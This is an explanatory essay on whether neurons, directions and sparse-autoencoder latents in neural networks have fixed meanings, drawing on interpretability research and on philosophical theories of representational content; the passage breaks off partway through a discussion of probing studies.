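# Do the Dimensions of a Learned Representation Have Fixed Meanings?

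## Dimensions, labels and tasks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Given a photograph or a passage of text, the network computes a list of numbers, then a second list from the first, and so on through a series of layers until the last list gives the output. The list at each layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, often name one dimension of such a list, for example "sentiment", "dog" or "Golden Gate Bridge". They disagree about whether such a name can be true of the dimension itself or only approximates what the dimension does for one dataset, one way of measuring or one task. Part of the disagreement arises because "dimension" has at least four meanings and "task" has three.

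### From an input to a vector

In the simplest kind of layer, a vector x becomes a new vector h by the rule

h = σ(Wx + b)

where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts W and b to improve the final output. Nothing in the procedure specifies what the seventh entry of h should stand for.

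A neuron is one entry of such a hidden layer, with its value taken after the nonlinear function. In a convolutional network (CNN), the standard design for images for many years, each unit applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so it produces a map of values rather than a single value. Language models use another design, the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the residual stream as a shared channel that each layer reads and adds its own output to. Within each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP block transforms each token's vector separately through a wide hidden layer. The units of that hidden layer are the transformer's neurons.

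The second kind of dimension is a direction, a weighted combination of coordinates. Its value for a given input is v·h, the sum of each coordinate times its weight in v. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Inside an MLP block, the neurons are arguably the natural axes, called a privileged basis, because σ acts on each of them separately. The residual stream has no such axes, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the computation. So researchers looking for a concept in the residual stream usually look for a direction.

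Even where neurons are the natural axes, many are hard to name simply. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) cites a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a layer with two coordinates can store three concepts in the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which lie 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, the vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so a later layer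 can identify the concept. When all three concepts are present, the vectors cancel to zero and the information is lost, so the scheme works only if few concepts occur together. It also makes the coordinates hard to label, because the first coordinate has the same value, −½, for the second and third concepts.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each of which requires a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two unrelated situations, the error falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition.

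The third kind of dimension came out of attempts to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ c + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Each item i is a latent, with a direction dᵢ and an activation fᵢ(h), which the SAE computes as the i-th entry of ReLU(Wₑ(h − c) + bₑ). Training penalises reconstruction errors. It also penalises the total size of the activations, which keeps most latents at zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They judged the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons, and many researchers switched from neurons to SAEs for that reason. Some have since returned to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse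 in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. A latent is a dimension of the SAE's description of a representation, which may or may not match how the original network divides up its computation.

Axes recovered from similarity data are even further from the network's own coordinates. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used 4.7 million judgements in which people picked the odd one out from three pictures of objects. They simulated the same task for VGG-16, a CNN for classifying images. For each of 20 million triplets, they took the network's vectors for the three images, found the pair with the largest dot product, and counted the remaining image as the odd one out. They then fitted a small table of non-negative numbers, mostly zeros,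 to predict each set of choices. The people's choices gave 68 axes and the network's gave 70. Labels for the network's axes included "food", "technology", "round" and "green". *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses a similar set of 66 axes, fitted to people's choices, including one for "animal-related". None of the network's 70 axes is a coordinate of VGG-16, so Mahner and colleagues had to fit a regression from the network's second-to-last layer to obtain the axes' values for new images.

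### How a dimension gets its label

A label describes in a few words what a dimension stands for. The dimension's content is what it actually stands for, whether or not anyone has described it correctly. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of working. Researchers can start with a component of the network and ask what its role is, or start with a concept and look for a component that matches it.

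People who start from a dimension usually run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by that dimension's value, and describe what the top ones have in common. Mahner and colleagues had twelve people do this for each of the network's axes. People who start from a concept more often train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from a representation. They collect inputs with and without the property and fit a model such as a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of the property as 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + a)). The fitted weights w form a direction, which they name after the property. A probe is one kind of readout, which is any function that takes a representation and produces an output. The network's later layers are also readouts.

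Neither procedure shows what the dimension does inside the network. To find out, researchers ablate the dimension, usually by setting it to zero or to its mean, or amplify it, and record how the output changes. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal case in which a neuron is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing its value moves the output towards or away from blue-related content. Here the evidence from inputs and outputs agrees, and hardly anyone would object to the label "blue".

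Ablation measures how important a dimension is to performance on a given task, not what the dimension encodes. A dimension might perfectly encode the main colour of a photograph and still have no importance for telling a cup from a bowl.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known early attempt to label units in large numbers. It labelled the units of several CNNs from a fixed vocabulary of objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled a set of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears. For each unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations. They then compared the region above that threshold with the region marked for each concept, using intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the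 total area they cover, with both areas summed over the dataset. A unit that scored above 0.04 for a concept counted as a detector for it. If a unit passed for several concepts, they kept only the one with the highest score.

That is a low bar, and the scores stay low even for good matches. The best "train" unit in one large network, ResNet-152, reached 0.293. This is partly because the threshold lets a unit fire at only 0.5% of locations, so it cannot cover a concept such as sky, which fills far more of the picture. But some of the mismatch is real. One unit that ranks among the best airplane detectors in its network fires on white ellipsoids as well as on jets. Bau and colleagues also asked human raters whether a label described most of a unit's strongest image patches. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a smaller CNN, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of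 labels that people had written. (These figures cover only the 194 of 256 units that people could interpret.) In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels. The human and automatic labels for a unit sometimes differed, as with "horizontal lines" and "crosswalk", and the method cannot assign a concept that is missing from its image set.

The strongest evidence that the labels correspond to something in the network comes from a rotation test. Earlier work had suggested that random combinations of units are as easy to interpret as single units, which would make the choice of axes arbitrary. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and repeated the labelling. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so the original axes matched human concepts better than the rotated ones did. Yet the rotated representation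 holds exactly the same information, and a network that undoes the rotation in its next step gives exactly the same outputs. A quantity is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. AlexNet's input-output behaviour does not by itself make the axes of a hidden layer identifiable. If anything does, it must be something further about the architecture or the training.

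### Two positions

Results like the rotation test encourage the view that a dimension has a content of its own. On this view, training gives the dimension its content, which stays the same whatever the input and whatever the network is doing with it, and a good label describes that content correctly. Labels can be wrong, and further work can correct them. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) takes a position close to this, estimating that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative.) *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replies to the essay, and the dispute is still open. Comparisons between networks also give the view some support. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* reports that many dimensions recur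 across 162 vision models, and that the recurring ones are the easiest for people to interpret.

The opposing view is that every label is an approximation, suited to particular data, a particular readout and a particular purpose. A person who calls a unit a "crosswalk" detector has chosen a vocabulary, a threshold and a level of detail, and other choices would have produced different but equally valid names. Barez and colleagues say the label "borzoi detector" may reflect subjective human choices, and they leave open whether several interpretations can be valid at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about labelling neurons, but they grant that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what one counts as a single concept. Cammarata concedes the same about the 90% figure.

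This does not yet establish the second view, because a rough label may stand for something definite. The "airplane" unit, for example, may have a stable content, pale elongated shapes, for which the image set had no word. Barez and colleagues allow for such cases when they define a concept as a reusable unit of information, identifiable across contexts, that need not have a natural human description. To show that labels can only be approximations, one would have to show that no better description would work for all the datasets, readouts and purposes in question. The fixed-content view, in turn, needs a description that still works outside the data that suggested it. Bricken and colleagues require roughly this of a good decomposition. The description of when a latent is active should make sense on a diverse dataset, including unusual inputs, and the effects of changing the latent should be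 consistent with that description. They stay agnostic on whether networks are made of such features or whether features are only "a convenient post-hoc description".

### Three senses of "task"

Both positions are about what happens to a label when the task changes, and "task" has at least three meanings here.

"Task" can mean what the network was trained to do, which clearly affects which labels are available. Bau and colleagues found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to add colour to colourless images. They also found more detectors, including object detectors, after training on scenes than after training on single objects. They guessed that units come to represent whatever the training task requires.

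It can also mean the task that a researcher uses to probe the network, such as marking regions in images, predicting a property or choosing the odd one out. The instructions alone may matter. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, three groups of people made odd-one-out choices for the same 190 objects. One group judged by appearance, another by function and the third by where the object would be found. The researchers built a separate model of object similarity from each group's choices.

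Finally, it can mean the job the network is doing at a given moment. A language model with the same weights can translate a sentence and then answer a history question.

Whether a dimension has a fixed meaning can depend on whether we compare training tasks, probing tasks or current uses, as one neuron shows. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron adds the token "John" to the output both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The meaning "adds John" is not fixed across training tasks, because the same architecture trained on protein sequences would have no "John" to add. Across probing tasks, the answer depends on the readout. The label "John" comes from what the neuron contributes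 to the output, while an automatic description of the inputs that activate it does not mention the name. Across current uses, the label fits both prompts, although identifying software and identifying an evangelist are very different tasks and two prompts are a small sample.

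## What would make a label true

The label "John" is true of the Llama neuron if it states the neuron's content. To check that, one needs to know what gives a number inside a network any content. Philosophers have long asked the same question about brain states, and Shea (2018) admits in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that they have no agreed answer. They usually separate the vehicle of a representation, the physical thing that carries it, from its content. On a map, for example, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is their content. Interpretability researchers often blur the two. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that they use "feature" both for a curve detector inside a network and for the curve in the picture. A dimension is a vehicle, so one can know its weights and every value it takes without knowing its content.

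### Correlation, consumers and functions

A theory of content has to leave room for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the "crude causal theory," which says a state represents whatever causes it, leaves none. Suppose someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper caused the person's "cat" state, so on this theory the state's content includes crumpled paper, and the person has made no mistake. Similarly, the airplane unit that also fires on white ellipsoids would have the content "jet or white ellipsoid" and could never misfire.

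Fred Dretske kept correlation but added the concept of function. For him, a state indicates a condition if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs, as long as the background stays normal. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would no longer do so if people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels rang them. A state represents a condition if its function is to indicate that condition, and it gets this function when evolution or learning recruits it because it indicates the condition. A state can fail to perform its function, so it can misrepresent.

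It can be hard to tell what something's function is, though, as Dretske's own example shows. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, which suits them. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up to their death. The history of the bacteria is consistent with two accounts of what the magnets are for. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, they have misrepresented where it is, but if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, they have worked correctly.

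Ruth Millikan looked instead at the consumers of a state, the systems that act on it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. On Millikan's account, the splash means whatever had to be true for diving to help beavers survive in the past. There had to be danger, so the splash means danger. It still means danger if many alarms are false, as long as diving helped often enough.

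Karen Neander held that an inner state represents whatever the mechanism that produces it was selected for responding to. A story by Paul Pietroski shows how far this is from Millikan's account. In the story, a mutation gives some of the kimu, who are colour-blind creatures, an inner state that red things cause. They enjoy the state so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's account the state means that there are no snorf around, but on Neander's it means red, because the absence of snorf never caused it. Pietroski adds that the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there, which seems to favour "red". Millikan accepts the odd result and replies that a state need not represent the properties that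 cause it. Otherwise a tortoise could not represent food as nutritious, since nobody can see nutritional value.

Shea's account applies most directly to trained networks. An internal state has content if it correlates with something in the world, or corresponds to it as a map does, and the system exploits that relation in its processing to help perform what Shea calls a task function. A task function is an outcome that the system produces from a range of inputs and under a range of conditions. Evolution, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival must have stabilised it, or someone must have designed the system to produce it. An image classifier can have task functions because learning and design both count. Shea's "task" is closer to the training task than to probing or current use.

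### The frog's fly detector

The standard test case for these theories is a frog, which darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Even if biologists knew exactly what the frog snaps at, which cells fire when it does, and what its ancestors ate, they would still have three plausible labels for the state that triggers the snap: "fly", "frog food" and "small dark moving thing". These labels imply different mistakes. If the frog snaps at a small dark pellet rolling past, that is a mistake under the first two labels but not the third. If it snaps at an edible beetle, that is a mistake only under "fly".

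Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine which label is correct. Flies and small dark moving things occurred together in the frog's habitat, so a tendency to snap at one was exactly as useful as a tendency to snap at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on which properties caused animals to survive. Hearts both pump and thump, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so the function of a heart is to pump. This rules out side effects that made no difference to survival, but in the frog's case both properties made a difference. Ancestral frogs caught their prey by responding to small dark moving things, and they survived because the prey was food.

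Millikan therefore chooses "frog food" and Neander something like "small dark moving thing". Shea chooses "nutritious flying object", arguing that this correlation explains the frog's success most directly. If we said instead that the state correlates with small dark moving things, we would also have to say that such things are usually nutritious to explain how the frog gets fed.

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects that this only identifies the explanation theorists find simplest. The frog exploits all three correlations equally. Shea argues in defence that explanatory relations are objective and that other sciences rely on them too. Egan agrees that the correlations are objective but says there are too many of them, and that only a theorist's interests single one out. On this view, content is a convenient gloss on causal facts that scientists could state without it. Neander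 (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that content pragmatism is stable, because when challenged it tends to turn into one of the views it was supposed to replace. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, which proposes its own solution, lists more than a dozen earlier attempts and reports a consensus that none is convincing.

The airplane unit poses the same problem. Neander's approach suggests the label "pale elongated shape". Millikan's suggests "airplane", if the unit helped to reduce training error because those shapes were airplanes. More images would not settle which label is right, because both approaches can be consistent with the unit's response to every image. This gives some support to the view that labels are approximations, but not to the view that content changes with the task, since each candidate label would apply to everything the frog or network does.

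### Harding's conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that many of these theories share and turns them into tests for language models. Harding considers a network that performs a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The earlier part of the network turns an input s into a vector h(s), and the later part turns h(s) into an output. The vectors for all the inputs in D represent a property Z, such as a word's part of speech, if they meet three conditions:

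1. Information: the vectors carry information about Z.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform D.
3. Misrepresentation: a vector can, at least in principle, be wrong about Z.

Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory, rather than as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe to predict Z and checks it on new inputs. The quantity of interest is the mutual information

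I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before one sees the vector and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The probe's expected cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees that the vectors carry a lot of information. For instance, if half the words in a dataset are nouns, the uncertainty about whether a word is a noun is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits.

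To test for use, the researcher alters h(s) so that probes for Z become less certain while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions. If the network uses the information about Z, its output should get worse in a way related to Z. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If the change leaves both at 50%, the model was probably using information about whether the subject is singular. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its prediction may be worse, but the change is not evidence that it was using that information. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher alters the vector so that the probes give the correct value of Z, and checks whether the output improves.

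Harding's example concerns BERT, an older language model, after extra training to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher first trains probes for part of speech on the vectors at some layer and confirms that they work on new sentences. Next, she blurs the part-of-speech information in the vectors for sentences that BERT classifies correctly, and checks that BERT then makes more mistakes where part of speech matters. Finally, she alters the vector for the waltz sentence until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while keeping their other predictions steady, such as the part of speech of "danced". If BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability, the original vector had misrepresented the word, as she suspected.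 If not, either the error lies elsewhere or the probes decode the vector differently from BERT. Harding presents this as a toy case and expects the explanation of such an error to be much more complicated.

The tests don't show whether a label such as "noun" is the only correct one. Two properties may be so closely correlated that no alteration affects one without the other. In some such cases, Harding says, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which one the vectors represent, which is the same problem as in the frog example.

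Harding also calls this notion of representation "task-relative", because D is part of the definition. Harding stipulates the task to avoid a separate dispute about whether the states of language models mean anything independently of human interpretation, so the relativity is not a finding about networks. The task can be any that the researcher wants to explain the network's performance on, not just the one it was trained on.

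### From use to task-relativity

Gauthier and Ivanova (2018) go further in *Does the brain represent words?*, calling it "meaningless" to speak of representations in the brain without specifying the mechanisms that use them and the task those mechanisms serve. They are criticizing brain decoding, in which researchers predict the properties of a stimulus from a brain scan and conclude that the brain represents those properties.

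Researchers compared brain scans of people reading 384 sentences with the vectors that seven language models produced for the same sentences. The models had been trained on very different tasks, including translation, matching captions to images and judging sentiment. For each model, they fitted a regression to predict a sentence's vector from a person's brain activity, then ranked all 384 sentences by how close their vectors were to the predicted one. A perfect prediction puts the right sentence at rank 0, and guessing gives an average rank of 192. The best models had average ranks around 100, and all except the sentiment model beat chance. The top four did not differ significantly.

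Presumably nobody in the scanner was doing all of these tasks at once, so we can infer little from a successful decoder about which task the brain was performing. This is a good reason to distrust labels based on decoding alone. But the experiment shows only that decoding doesn't settle what a representation's content is, not that the content varies. Gauthier and Ivanova allow that several mechanisms may use the same feature, and they found that most of the models' vectors could partly predict one another.

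To conclude that content itself varies, one needs a further argument, which might go like this:

1. A state has content only if something uses it.
2. Use is always use by some consumer, a component that takes the state as input.
3. Different tasks involve different consumers.
4. So the content of a state differs from task to task.

The claim that content requires use is plausible, because activity can easily carry information without being used. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026), Pohl, Walker and colleagues imagine a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Activity in one brain area tracks ripeness and drives the decision. Some of it spills over into another area that plays no part in the decision. A decoder could read ripeness from either area, but it would be odd to say that the second area represents ripeness for the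 person.

Even so, a state might need a user to represent anything at all, even if the user doesn't determine what it represents. On Neander's account, a state represents the causes its producer evolved to respond to, so a new consumer could leave its content unchanged. The argument therefore needs a consumer-based theory such as Millikan's, and the kimu example gives some reason to hesitate before accepting one. Even Millikan's theory does not guarantee the conclusion, because different consumers can rely on the same content. If one beaver dives at the splash and another gathers its young, both rely on the splash to mean danger.

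The second premise is hard to deny, but it does not specify what counts as one consumer. Every later layer of a transformer can read from the residual stream, so a single vector may have dozens of consumers during a single task. If each layer counts separately, content might already vary within the task, and changing the task would not be a special source of variation. If everything downstream counts as one consumer, a network with frozen weights has the same consumer for every task. Harding's main tests treat the whole later part of the network as the downstream system, but Harding also suggests testing one layer at a time.

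### Do different tasks involve different consumers?

The answer depends on what "task" means. If researchers retrain a network for a new purpose, the later layers that use the vector usually change. The vector itself often changes too, and then we are comparing two representations rather than two uses of one.

If only the probing task changes, the argument fails. A frozen network's consumers are its own later layers, not a researcher's probe. Training a probe to find plural nouns and then past tenses changes nothing in the network. In Harding's tests, probes stand in for whatever the later layers do, so they should resemble those layers, for example by being small and perhaps linear. Pohl and colleagues draw a similar distinction for brains. A decoder used to measure how much information a response carries may be as complex as the data allow, but one used to model how the brain reads that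 response should be no more powerful than the brain's own mechanism. Neither kind of decoder gives the response its content. A new readout does count as a consumer if it becomes part of the system, as when researchers add a classifier to BERT and train the two together to judge grammar.

It is harder to decide what happens when the same frozen network does different jobs. Its weights stay the same, but its later layers combine each dimension with everything else in the context, so they may use the same value differently. Suppose that h is 1 when a picture contains a pale elongated shape and 0 otherwise, and that c is 1 for airport scenes and 0 for scenes at sea. Two later neurons compute

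a = ReLU(h + c − 1)

b = ReLU(h − c)

and a makes the answer "airplane" more likely, while b does the same for "boat". When h is 1 at an airport, a is 1 and b is 0. At sea, a is 0 and b is 1. When h is 0, so are both neurons. No weight has changed, yet the same value of h supports different answers.

A consumer-based theorist could say that h means "airplane" at airports and "boat" at sea, because those are the conditions under which each use succeeds. Neander's approach would give "pale elongated shape" in both places. Or h may never mean "airplane", and only a does, since a combines the shape with the scene. So someone who holds the fixed-content view can explain the example with a more general label for h, and a relativist can explain it with two specific ones. Shea discusses similar cases in the brain, including prefrontal activity behind choices that depend on colour and motion. Researchers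 can study whether real networks contain many dimensions like h by changing a dimension's value in different contexts.

So the argument that content varies with the task works for a frozen network only if a consumer-based theory of content is correct and later layers rely on different facts about the world in different contexts. If one description covers all of a dimension's uses, as "John" seems to for the Llama neuron's two prompts, a change in use is no reason to change the label.

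### What exactly varies

It helps to ask which relation between a state and the world is supposed to change. Pohl and colleagues separate four respects in which a response r can be linked to a feature s. Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about s that r removes. Specificity is the share of the variation in r that s accounts for. Invariance to some other feature n means that r does not depend on n once s is fixed. In symbols:

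sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

All three range from 0 to 1. The fourth, functionality, is causal and concerns whether later processes get their information about s from r. Statistics can provide some evidence of this, but the best evidence comes from changing r directly and observing the effect on behaviour.

A response can score high on some of these measures and low on others. Suppose that apples are ripe or unripe and come in red or blue packaging, with all four combinations equally common, and that r takes a different value for each combination. One can read ripeness perfectly from r, so its sensitivity to ripeness is 1. But r carries 2 bits, and ripeness accounts for only one of them, so specificity is ½. The other bit depends entirely on the packaging, so invariance to packaging is 0. If the person's decision depends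 only on the ripeness part, r is also functional for ripeness. The label "ripe" then describes how the brain uses the response but leaves out the packaging, which accounts for half of the information in r.

All these measures depend on which features the researcher includes. If ripe apples are always red in an experiment, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Testing apples that stay green when ripe would reveal the mistake. A better dataset can correct this label, but the dispute over the frog remains even when everyone agrees on the results of every such test.

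One can also let n be the task. Pohl and colleagues warn against dismissing a response because it carries a feature only during some tasks, since the brain may represent a feature only when it has to. They discuss experiments on the parietal cortex, some of which found responses to the number of items in a display, while others found that the size of the items mattered as well. Both results could hold if neurons respond to a mixture of quantities most of the time, and specifically to number when the task requires it. The task would then change what drives the response. In the example of airports and boats, by contrast, h responds to the same shapes throughout, and only its effect on the output changes. "The meaning changes with the task" could describe either case, but a researcher who examined only the inputs would miss the change in h's effect.

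### Whether content divides up by dimension

All of this assumes that each dimension means something. Much work on SAEs also assumes that the features on a list of latents are the basic parts of everything the network computes, and that each can be understood on its own. If so, a long enough list of labels would describe the whole computation. Researchers have good evidence that networks represent many concepts as directions, but that doesn't show that networks represent everything that way.

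A single direction in a network may encode how many times the network has repeated some internal step. This count can have a precise role without matching anything in the input or output. Someone who sorted inputs by its value could easily find no pattern and call the dimension uninterpretable. The label "loop counter" would be true, but only someone who understood the surrounding procedure could tell.

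There may also be no unique list of features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, with separate directions for colour and shape. An SAE with six latents can learn one for each colour and each shape. A larger SAE may instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red triangle" or "blue square". Each of the nine labels would fit the inputs well, but the list would not show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

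Some of a system's knowledge may not correspond to any item on a list of labels. A chess program can rank one move above another because a search through a huge number of positions favoured it. The program must record the ranking somewhere, but no single state has to represent the reason for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. An explicit label can also leave a lot unexplained. Even if a latent is correctly labelled "Arabic", we still do not know whether it responds to the alphabet or to the grammar, which depends on the computation that feeds it.

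These are serious objections to treating a catalogue of latents as a complete account of a network. They are much weaker against individual labels, because a network can carry some things explicitly and others tacitly. They do suggest that a dimension's content may depend on its role in a larger computation, but that role can stay the same when the task changes. A loop counter, for example, counts repetitions whether the loop is helping to translate a sentence or to add two numbers.

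## Telling what a dimension encodes from how much a task relies on it

A task can rely heavily on a dimension that carries no information about the answer. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why with two channels of a brain recording. One picks up the signal that the researchers want plus interference from the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. Let s be the signal and d the heartbeat, and suppose that they are independent and that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The representation then has two dimensions:

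z₁ = s + d

z₂ = d

The best readout for s is z₁ − z₂. It gives z₂ a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight on z₁, but only because subtracting z₂ cancels the heartbeat. On its own, z₂ carries no information about s. If the task is to predict d instead, z₂ alone gives the answer and z₁ gets a weight of 0, although z₁ has a correlation of 1/√2 (about 0.71) with d.

Ablation doesn't settle what z₂ encodes either. If we set z₂ to zero and leave the readout for s as it is, the readout gives s + d. The error, d, has as much variance as s, so the share of variance explained drops from 1 to 0. This drop measures how much the existing readout depends on z₂. If we refit the readout after the ablation, it becomes ½z₁ and the share drops only to 0.5. This smaller drop measures what z₂ contributes that a new linear readout can't get from z₁. The fixed readout is usually the relevant one for a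 frozen network, because the later layers aren't retrained after an ablation.

The uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two experimental conditions differ only in the first channel, whose correlation with the condition is 0.83. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and the second helps cancel it. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition.

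To find out which channels contain the signal, Haufe and colleagues convert the weights w into what they call an activation pattern:

a = Σw / Var(w·z)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. In the heartbeat example, Σ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The readout for s has w = (1, −1), which gives the pattern (1, 0), so only z₁ contains s. The readout for d has w = (0, 1), which gives (1, 1), so both channels contain d. Neuroscientists still use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applies it to decoders of magnetic brain recordings before comparing regions.

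The same caution applies to probes, because researchers often use a probe's fitted weights to name a direction. The weights specify how to predict the property from the vector, given everything else that varies in it. When the property changes, the vector may move in a different direction from the weights. In this example, the weights are (1, −1), but the vector moves along (1, 0).

### What a probe's accuracy measures

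If a probe predicts a property well on new inputs, that kind of probe can extract the property from the representation. But the probe's accuracy may come partly from what it learned in training rather than from what the representation encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary, and the word kept that tag wherever it occurred. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

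A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% of the real tags right but also 92.8% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. The larger probe's success is therefore weak evidence that ELMo organises words by part of speech, since that probe could learn nearly any assignment of tags to words.

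Selectivity also depends on what else the representation encodes. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both part-of-speech tagging and the control task. So which layer represents parts of speech better depends on whether one counts the accuracy that comes from identifying the word.

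Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the control penalises memorisation, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity gave the wrong result. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation can't encode a random task. A representation that identifies the word already contains most of what the random task requires.

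Controls work better when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on hidden states from language models' step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching in a given state will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control. In Llama 3.1 8B, their AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one, was on average 0.284 higher than the control's. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the average margin was 0.263. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position, but it doesn't show what else they detect.

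Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Even when it does, the property may be useless for the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on data in which certain properties could not help with the task. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They started with a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs and selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in this set, so it could not help a network choose an answer. They made similar sets with only singular subjects and only singular objects, and for comparison they trained networks on equally large samples of the original data.

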